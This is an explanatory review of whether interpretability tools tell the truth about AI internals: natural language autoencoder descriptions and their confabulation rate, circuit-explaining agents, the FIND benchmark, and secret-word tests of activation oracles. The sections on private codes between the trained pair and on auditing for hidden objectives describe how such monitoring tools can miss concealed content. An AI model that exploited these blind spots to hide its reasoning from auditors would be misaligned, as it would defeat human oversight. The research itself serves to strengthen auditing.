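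The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is text, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as a number can. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even readable.

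The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, a preliminary stage of training, and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

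These figures are for the kind of text used in training, about 95% of which resembles the general text that language models learn from. The rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Overfitting is probably not a serious problem, although the definition of FVE doesn't mention held-out text. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* reports an FVE of 0.712 for Anthropic's public models on text kept out of training. It is less certain that the figures hold for long conversations and coding sessions, which Anthropic wants to audit but which made up little of the training text.

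FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different target models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information.

### Where outside knowledge enters

Starting from copies of the target should reduce the mismatch in knowledge. But without further training, a copy produces nonsense because it was never trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. The warm start teaches it what a description looks like, using examples written by a different model.

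Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the cut-off passages but not the activations. They asked it for the four or five features that would matter most to a language model predicting the next words, and told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the text.

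One of these passages describes the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed, that the narrative was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that quotations in the section headings suggested dialogue would follow. These are sensible guesses about how a model might process the passage, but the verbalizer learns to write such guesses whether or not the target model processes it that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully, and that the style of Claude's summaries persists through the later training.

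Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, altered Claude's guesses to see how much they matter. NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in the guesses and to the guesses' general sentiment. But when the warm start consisted entirely of implausible statements, the finished NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Two NLAs with almost equal reconstruction scores can therefore give incompatible explanations of the same activation, and the scores provide no reason to prefer either.

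The LessWrong post mentions someone else's experiment that applied the text-only baseline from the previous section to reconstruction. A language model wrote descriptions from the input text, without access to the activation, and these reconstructed the activation about as well as the real verbalizer's descriptions did. This report is second-hand, but if it is correct, a high FVE doesn't show that a description came from reading the activation.

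Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes. The reconstruction error alone would not reveal this, so knowledge-mismatch experiments like those of Li and colleagues are still needed.

### How often the descriptions are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims in each description that could be checked against the text, then judged whether each was true and how specific it was. The researchers call the rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed roughly flat throughout training.

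Broad themes were more reliable than details. In a description of a passage about Korean historical records, the Joseon dynasty is a theme, a historical figure's name is more specific, and an alleged quotation is more specific still. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbalizer wrote that this passage referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Themes are easier to get right because a rough reading of the activation is enough to identify the dynasty but not the name of the book.

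Claims that appeared in more than one description were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims in the final description had appeared in earlier ones. The verbalizer writes each description separately, so a random invention is unlikely to recur. But a bias in the verbalizer could recur at every token, so repetition offers little protection against a mistaken belief or a habit learned from Claude.

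Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the detail that makes these descriptions attractive. In the drug example, someone following the advice would accept "medical text" and doubt a single mention of the interaction, even if the activation represented that interaction.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared every claim in the explanations with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported.

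Those percentages may overstate the verbalizer's error rate, because a claim counts as unsupported if the source does not state or imply it. A correct statement about what the target predicts will come next could therefore count against the verbalizer, and Claude's warm-start summaries contain many such statements. The judge, also a language model, had to quote exact evidence before it could label a claim supported. Even with generous allowance for these factors, a reader can't assume that an individual claim is correct.

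### More useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three open-weight models. An index that combines unsupported claims with faults in the writing rose with FVE, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the model. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated, so this does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The rise differs from the flat rate in Anthropic's own models, possibly because the targets and judges were different.

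The same descriptions became more useful. Lek and colleagues took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had DeepSeek answer questions such as "Who lent the book?" from a description alone. They divided the probability it gave the right answer when using the correct description by the probability when using the other text's description. The average natural logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps, so the correct description went from typically making the right answer two or three times as likely to making it three to eleven times as likely.

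A false description can still be informative. One source text contained the sentence "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The verbalizer gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell, and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong and contradict each other, but a reader would learn that the passage reveals somebody's real name. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" also look a little like "Grizzell".

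The LessWrong post tested how much such details contribute. Its author replaced the names, numbers and quotations in descriptions with others of the same type, and FVE on Anthropic's public models fell by 0.394. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics reduced it by only 0.103. The author's own NLA showed the same pattern less strongly, and about 90% of its specific claims were unsupported. The reconstructor was therefore relying heavily on details that were mostly false.

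*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) seems at first to have found the opposite. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. Reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. That figure is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, a topic known to be present in the activation was recovered only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 to adjust for this still gives less than 8%, though the two checks are too different for this to be more than a rough estimate.

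The two results are compatible if reconstruction depends on the details collectively. In one of the post's examples, a description mentioned both Bing Maps and Redmond, Washington. Either points to Microsoft, so changing one would probably do little harm if the other remained. When the author changed both, to Stripe and Austin, the reconstruction collapsed. Dingeto likewise found that reconstruction survived a paraphrase but not the removal of the content words.

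The activation may not contain the exact details. Dingeto trained probes to recover information from it, and they did about 6% better than chance on specific facts and 18% better on the general meaning. The verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries to include names and quotations. If the activation indicates only the kind of name, the verbalizer may well write a plausible name of that kind, which helps the reconstructor but misleads the reader.

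### Wording that only the trained pair understands

Two models that train together can also develop a private code. Suppose a verbalizer starts writing "the lamp is green" whenever the seller in a story comes from the coast, and the reconstructor learns the association. The false statement then helps the reconstructor rebuild the part of the activation that represents the seller, but it misleads a human reader about the lamp and tells them nothing about the seller.

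Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text was a fixed template with blanks filled in, so Dingeto knew which claims were true. All five runs of standard training produced false statements that the reconstruction depended on. In one case, the statement was about a blank that came later in the text than the activation, so the verbalizer had no access to its contents.

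To test whether these were private codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. For the blanks with suspected codes, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their influence, so the drop can't be explained by the replacement simply being a worse reconstructor.

Dingeto found these codes in the artificial setting, not in the released NLA. The evidence on full-sized NLAs is mostly reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. In some early runs without the warm start, however, the text had degenerated into gibberish while FVE kept rising. Denamganaï (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) had another model rewrite descriptions from a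 released Qwen NLA. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of a different conversation would, although one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far.

Paraphrasing an explanation can detect a code that depends on particular words, but not one that consists of false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves those claims. For example, "The lamp is green" keeps its meaning when translated into French, so a reconstructor that reads French could still apply the code. Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a better test.

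However, private codes are unlikely to carry most of the information in the released NLAs' descriptions. Lek and colleagues gave DeepSeek, which had no part in training the NLAs, a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, and it chose the right one 97% to 99% of the time.

### When one claim is wrong

An NLA might pick out the right activation without helping anyone decide whether a particular claim about it is true. Denamganaï tested these two abilities separately on 40 real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor converted each candidate description into an activation, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the original. This should be easier than a human reader's task, since a person can't compare a description with the activation directly.

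The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model alter one claim in the correct description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and used only the cases where a second check confirmed that the meaning had changed. The original description won 60.2% of these comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

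Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically in six ways. The original description beat the altered one between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time. These near-chance results mainly show that a single word matters little, and they are weaker evidence about truth than the 60.2% result because the replacements did not always make the description false.

The geometry explains why. The reconstruction typically differs from the original activation by an angle of 22 degrees, and changing one token moves it by only 1.6 degrees. The movement is also almost at right angles to the existing error. If it were exactly at right angles, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

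$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for descriptions with one altered claim was also 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The reconstructor therefore treats a false claim in familiar words as a better description than the original claims in new words.

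Denamganaï's comparison of true and false claims assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues' judge found no support for 93% of the claims made by the released NLA for the same Qwen model. Many of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, in which case there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original. The activation came from a single position near the end of each conversation, and may no longer have distinguished trademarks from copyright.

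The angle measurements do not depend on that assumption. With an error of 22 degrees, one claim has a tiny effect whether it is true or false, so a good reconstruction is hardly any evidence for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a milder version of this conclusion by deleting claims. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any single claim.

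### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues think part of the trouble is that the reconstructor has to commit to one guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly states that it points east or west. This rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, so no single guess has a lower expected error than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In general, for activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible expected error given a description $z$ is

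$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}\mid z] \rVert$$

which depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The verbalizer's reward combines the results over many levels of noise. The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

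| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA was nearly as useful as the retrained standard version. It scored within about one percentage point of that version at classifying the source text and choosing its continuation. It ranged from four points worse to two points better at predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. It also made fewer writing errors.

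That is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever helps predict the activation, and that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

The LessWrong post describes a more direct approach, which rewards the verbalizer for names and numbers that appear in the source text. The share of names and numbers that did appear there rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 training steps, while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false names were not necessary for that level of reconstruction. However, this reward also encourages the verbalizer to reproduce the input, which is the text-inversion problem again. Lek and colleagues avoided supervision from the source text because it would draw descriptions away from what can be learned only from the activation.

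Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target instead. It trains small classifiers alongside the target to keep chosen facts easy to read from the target's activations. In the artificial texts, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. An independent probe could also check the claims. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

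This requires choosing the facts in advance and retraining the model being studied. It could make a known drug interaction easier to check, but it would not help check one that nobody had thought to include.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than the error rate. Their example is a description with two parts. The first part, that an activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part, that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news, characterises what the activation does. If the second part were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the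 reconstruction, regardless of which account of the activation's purpose was correct.

They interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. This would be expected if claims help the reconstruction more the closer they are to the right subject, with true claims helping most because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the target was doing.

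One objection is that descriptions improve as reconstruction does. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the announcement for general readers, presents this as a main result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support it with five tests where they could predict what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

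But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would do well on all five tests. The tests, like Lek and colleagues' questions about who lent the book, therefore mostly measure how much the description reveals about the input. Šekrst and Geld agree that reconstruction rewards such identifying information, so the improvement, though real, isn't evidence against their argument.

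Šekrst and Geld's claim that the score is completely insensitive to characterisation is too strong. Suppose the target apologises in two conversations, sincerely in one and as a joke in the other, and its activations differ as a result. A description that gets the intention right should then produce a better reconstruction, because stating the intention helps to identify the activation. They accept that such words can move the reconstruction, but object that the words earn credit for moving it and not for being true.

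Whether a phrase that improves the score is also accurate depends on how the reconstructor learned it. The reconstructor first learned what kind of activation goes with "softening bad news" from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. If those guesses were usually right, the phrase could be a reasonable label for the activation. If Claude used the phrase for every apology, the reconstructor would have learned the same association, and the phrase would improve the score whenever the target apologised for any reason. Even if the association were correct, the score would do little to expose a single false claim, because one claim has so little effect on it.

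Claims about causes are harder to defend. "The activation represents Texas" and "the activation makes the model answer Austin" might identify the same activation equally well, but only the second predicts what would happen if someone changed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed some activations using edited descriptions. This is better evidence for causal claims because the result depends on the target model's own behaviour.

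Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs should report identifying and characterising statements separately, and that testers should check a sample of the characterising statements by intervening on the target. They would also publish the error rate for claims about the input and treat it as a minimum for claims about the model's thinking. The first two suggestions are sensible, but the third is more doubtful. An activation might represent the model's current plan more clearly than it represents a name from three paragraphs earlier, so claims about the plan could be more accurate.

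Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works best in the cases where it is least needed. Researchers can confirm why a model switched into Russian by finding the faulty training examples, but when a production model has a hidden objective, they have no planted answer to compare with the description.

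## Comparison with answers already known

If researchers already know what part of a target model does, they can compare an explanation with the right answer. They may know because published work describes that part, because they built it themselves, or because they trained a particular fact into the target. But the explainer may already have this knowledge too, so it could give the right answer without using any information from the target.

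### Repeating a published analysis

A circuit is a set of model components, mostly attention heads, that together perform one task. The best-known example is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the published account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

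Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of this kind, covering circuits of 8 to 64 components. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups by function. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and explained each one separately. Claude then grouped the components using those explanations. GPT-5, the judge, read each explanation and chose the closest match among the original paper's group descriptions.

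The judge picks from a short list, so some matches will be correct by luck. A judge choosing at random would be right half the time on the paper's year-comparison task, which has two groups, and one time in seven on the Pythia-160M version of IOI, which has seven.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. It also designed sensible experiments, such as an IOI prompt about a company and a client to test whether a head depended on the names being people. But the agent did only about as well as the one-pass version, which read a fixed set of results and answered once. Both came fairly close to the published analyses but didn't consistently match them.

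Haklay and colleagues think the agent's ability to revise its hypotheses is an advantage that this comparison doesn't measure, because only the final answer is scored. The extra experiments may also have added little on these tasks, or neither system may have needed many experiments because Claude already knew some of the answers.

### When the answer is in the training data

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. It had no search tool, so this information came from its training. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. A judge that knows the published account could recognise a vague version of it and fill in the missing parts, which is a problem even if the explainer doesn't know the account.

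The explanations gave little sign that Claude already knew the paper's findings. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's. One exception was the one-pass system's explanation of head 9 in layer 9, which used the term "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on IOI, although Claude could recite the answers when asked. Imperfect scores and wording that differs from the paper's are therefore poor evidence that an explainer hasn't memorized the findings.

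An explainer can also guess the published answer. In the paper on entity tracking, the target model reads that the apple is in box C and the cat is in box D, then has to complete "Box C contains the". Claude didn't acknowledge knowing the paper, but it proposed an algorithm much like the published one. Almost anyone who reads the prompt could guess that some components find the right box and others fetch its contents. A tester can measure how well guessing works by having the explainer write explanations from the task prompts alone and scoring them in the usual way.

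To find out whether the systems used their experimental results on IOI, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results with noise. For each experiment, they shuffled the real numbers and mixed the two versions:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{real result} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled result}$$

The system gets the real results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. This is good evidence that they were using the results, because an explainer that relied entirely on memory would do equally well at every level.

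Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have been relying on memory, or it may have recovered the real pattern from the noisy numbers. Suppose a head gives one of five tokens 80% of its attention and the others 5% each. At $\alpha = 0.7$, shuffling can make a wrong token look most important on any single prompt. But if each prompt is shuffled separately, the wrong token varies between prompts, so the right token still averages 38% over many prompts and each of the others 15.5%. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the gap shrinks to 26% against 18.5%, which is much easier to miss in a small sample.

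The drop at high noise doesn't rule out help from memory at low noise either. Claude might recognise a familiar pattern in clean results, recall the published label, and abandon it when the results no longer fit. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memorization can't fully explain the systems' behaviour. A more decisive test would use a copy of GPT-2 trained from a different random start, where head 9 in layer 9 would probably do something else. Memory and evidence would then lead to different answers, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA.

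### Errors in the answer key

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

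That is still a strong tendency, and the original label described the head's role in IOI, which may differ from its behaviour on ordinary text. But an explainer that accurately reported the mixed behaviour could score lower than one that recited the paper. Haklay and colleagues found similar disagreements in the entity-tracking circuit, where several heads did not consistently fetch the contents of the box, contrary to the original paper.

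They propose a measure that doesn't need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's output. One set of weights determines where a head attends (KQ), and another determines what information it passes on (OV). Haklay and colleagues exchange each set separately and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

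$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

Here JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities. The next step is to calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The table gives the scores for random groups, the published groups, and the average groupings from the two automated systems.

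| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published analyses. Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on IOI in Pythia-160M, the task with the doubtful previous-token label.

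The measure tests only how an explainer groups the heads, not what it writes about them. Swapping the descriptions of two groups would leave the score unchanged. The measure doesn't rule out memorization either, since an explainer that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

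### Functions built from a description

Disputes about the right answer are less likely if the tester builds the function being explained. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such functions. Some operate on numbers or strings of letters, and others imitate neurons that respond to a concept. To imitate a neuron, *FIND* gives the language model Vicuna-13B a hidden concept, such as road transport, and asks it whether an input word is associated with it. The function's output is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

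A GPT-4 agent exploring the road-transport function first tried words such as "cat", "tree", "house" and "car", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tested other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. The agent concluded that the function responded to ground transport. The values don't follow the concept perfectly, since "bicycle" scored 0.41. Across all 140 concepts, words that people had listed as relevant averaged 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words taken from other concepts.

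To score a description, a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna reads it and picks which of three words the function responds to, such as "Athena", "skiing" or "GPU" for a Greek mythology function. Each function has ten such tests, and guessing would get a third of them right. Schwettmann and colleagues found this more sensitive than asking a model to grade descriptions directly, for example when distinguishing "transportation" from "road transportation". But two of the three words are drawn at random from other functions, so many tests will be easy. The description "ancient history" would be enough to pick "Athena", much as "medical text" was enough when the negatives were random.

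For functions on numbers, the explainer writes code $g$ to reproduce the true function $f$. It passes if its normalised error is below 0.1:

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

In one example, the true function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 tested points on both sides of the fall, getting 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but then contradicted these results by writing that the fall happens between −6 and 0. The NMSE of its answer over the whole test range of −128 to 128 is still only about 0.04, so the answer would pass, and knowing the true function doesn't help much when the pass mark is this lenient.

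The *FIND* benchmark has been public since 2023, so later explainers may have trained on its functions. Testers can avoid this by generating new functions, which an explainer can't have memorized. Guessing is harder to prevent, since an explainer that gets "Berlin" for "Germany" will probably guess that the function gives capitals. Some *FIND* functions therefore include arbitrary exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia. The explainer can't infer these exceptions from general knowledge, so it has to find them by testing.

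*FIND* is less informative about how an explainer handles concepts it doesn't know. Every imitation neuron was built from a short English phrase that Vicuna understood, and a larger model such as GPT-4 will nearly always know the same concept. A natural unit, however, may respond to an obscure drug interaction or to something with no name. Success on *FIND* shows that an explainer can work out which familiar concept is involved, but explaining natural units can also require describing unfamiliar ones.

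### Circuits built to a known design

Researchers also use circuits with known components to test the scores that decide what an explainer should explain. To check a proposed circuit, they usually run the model while replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit. They may use signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals, or zeros. The circuit is considered faithful if the output stays close to the intact model's:

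$$F(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit $S$ assign to possible outputs, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them. A higher $F$ is better.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four published circuits, including IOI, and ten from InterpBench, a set of small models built to perform a known computation in a known way. For each circuit, they made alternatives by swapping some of its components for others. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the intact model's answer more often on 100 held-out prompts, always using resampling.

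When the faithfulness score also used resampling, it ranked the circuit with worse held-out behaviour above the better one in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of alternatives to the published circuits, depending on the task. For InterpBench, the range was 0.7% to 16.3%. Errors were more common among circuits found by automated search, which are the ones researchers need to choose between. On the published tasks, these errors occurred in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

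Many of these errors are minor. With resampling, the median loss from choosing the wrong alternative to a published circuit was one percentage point, or about one prompt in a hundred, so many of the errors may be due to chance. The results were much worse when signals were replaced with zeros. On the year-comparison task, selecting by score then gave the worse alternative 53.4% of the time, and the average loss from these mistakes was 25.5 points.

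Geng and colleagues think the replacements disturb the circuit's own components, which depend on signals from outside it. They selected 100 consistent errors and, in 96 of them, found a way to restore some of the original outside signals that made the better circuit rank higher, including on held-out prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the result would be less impressive if the same search could also reverse correct rankings. It still shows that the score can depend on what happens outside the circuit being judged.

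This study does not use a language model to write explanations, so there is no explainer that could have leaked knowledge. But a language model asked to explain a badly chosen circuit could describe every component accurately and still be wrong about how the target performs the task. Haklay and colleagues' agent did not face this problem because it received the published components.

The constructed circuits were a more reliable answer key. InterpBench's known circuits agreed with their intact models on at least 97% of held-out answers, while the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed on only 34%. But constructed circuits may make scoring look easier than it is. Among circuits found by automated search, the score with resampling was wrong in 8.7% of InterpBench pairs and 18.0% of pairs from ordinary pretrained models.

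### Secret words

Fine-tuning lets testers plant a known answer in a much larger model. In the secret-word task, they train a copy of a model to give hints about one word without writing it, then ask a verbalizer to name the word from the copy's activations. Karvonen and colleagues used the task to evaluate their Activation Oracles.

The task puts a firm limit on what an oracle can achieve from its own knowledge. Suppose there are twenty copies of the target, each with a different word, and the oracle receives no activations. Its input is then the same for all twenty. If it names word $w$ with probability $q_w$, its average accuracy is

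$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_w q_w \le \frac{1}{20}$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Even an oracle that has memorized the list of words can't average more than 5%.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran this test on four oracles, with 6,000 samples each. When the oracles answered freely, they named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. The targets' text never contained the word, so the oracles couldn't have got it by reconstructing the text. But accuracy differed as much as tenfold between words, so the test's twenty words are a fairly small sample despite the thousands of prompts.

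The task is harder for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because they describe an activation without receiving a question about it. When Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs unchanged to fine-tuned copies of a model, the NLAs still named the concealed words, so auditors may not need to train a new verbalizer for each copy.

Unlike the tester, an auditor doesn't know the secret word and would still have to pick it out of the descriptions. If the secret is "moon" and the word appears in a fifth of the descriptions, unrelated words may appear just as often. Running the same text through the original model could help, because a word that appears only for the fine-tuned copy is more likely to have come from the fine-tuning.

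These results probably overstate how easily a verbalizer could find a secret that a model learned in ordinary training. The fine-tuning here concentrates on one word, and the prompts ask for hints about it, so the word should be prominent in the activations. A fact learned in ordinary training may be inactive in most conversations. An unchanged verbalizer might also be less accurate on a model that has been fine-tuned more extensively.

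### How confident to be in an answer

Because every secret-word answer is plainly right or wrong, the task can also show whether an oracle's confidence is justified. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

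The $N$ answers are sorted into ten confidence bands, with $n_b$ answers in band $b$. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Auditors also want correct answers to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, which the AUC measures.

The calibration study compared five ways of measuring confidence. The simplest is to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the same question twenty times and use the share of answers that agree. A third, forced choice, is to give the oracle the twenty candidate words and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The table gives the accuracy of free and forced answers, and the AUC for these three measures.

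| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. In one pair of answers about a model hiding "blue", the oracle wrote 100% confidence for both the right answer and a wrong one, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

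Forced choice was more accurate because the oracles often had relevant information that didn't appear in their free answers. Most wrong free answers named none of the twenty candidates. They were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or sometimes blank. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice produced the right word. A poor free answer therefore doesn't show that the activation lacks the information. But forced choice requires a list that includes the answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have.

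Without such a list, auditors can use agreement as a measure of confidence. At the standard randomness setting, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged about 0.13 across the four oracles, compared with 0.67 for the written number. Adjusting the randomness improves calibration further, and Torrielli and colleagues found that five words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

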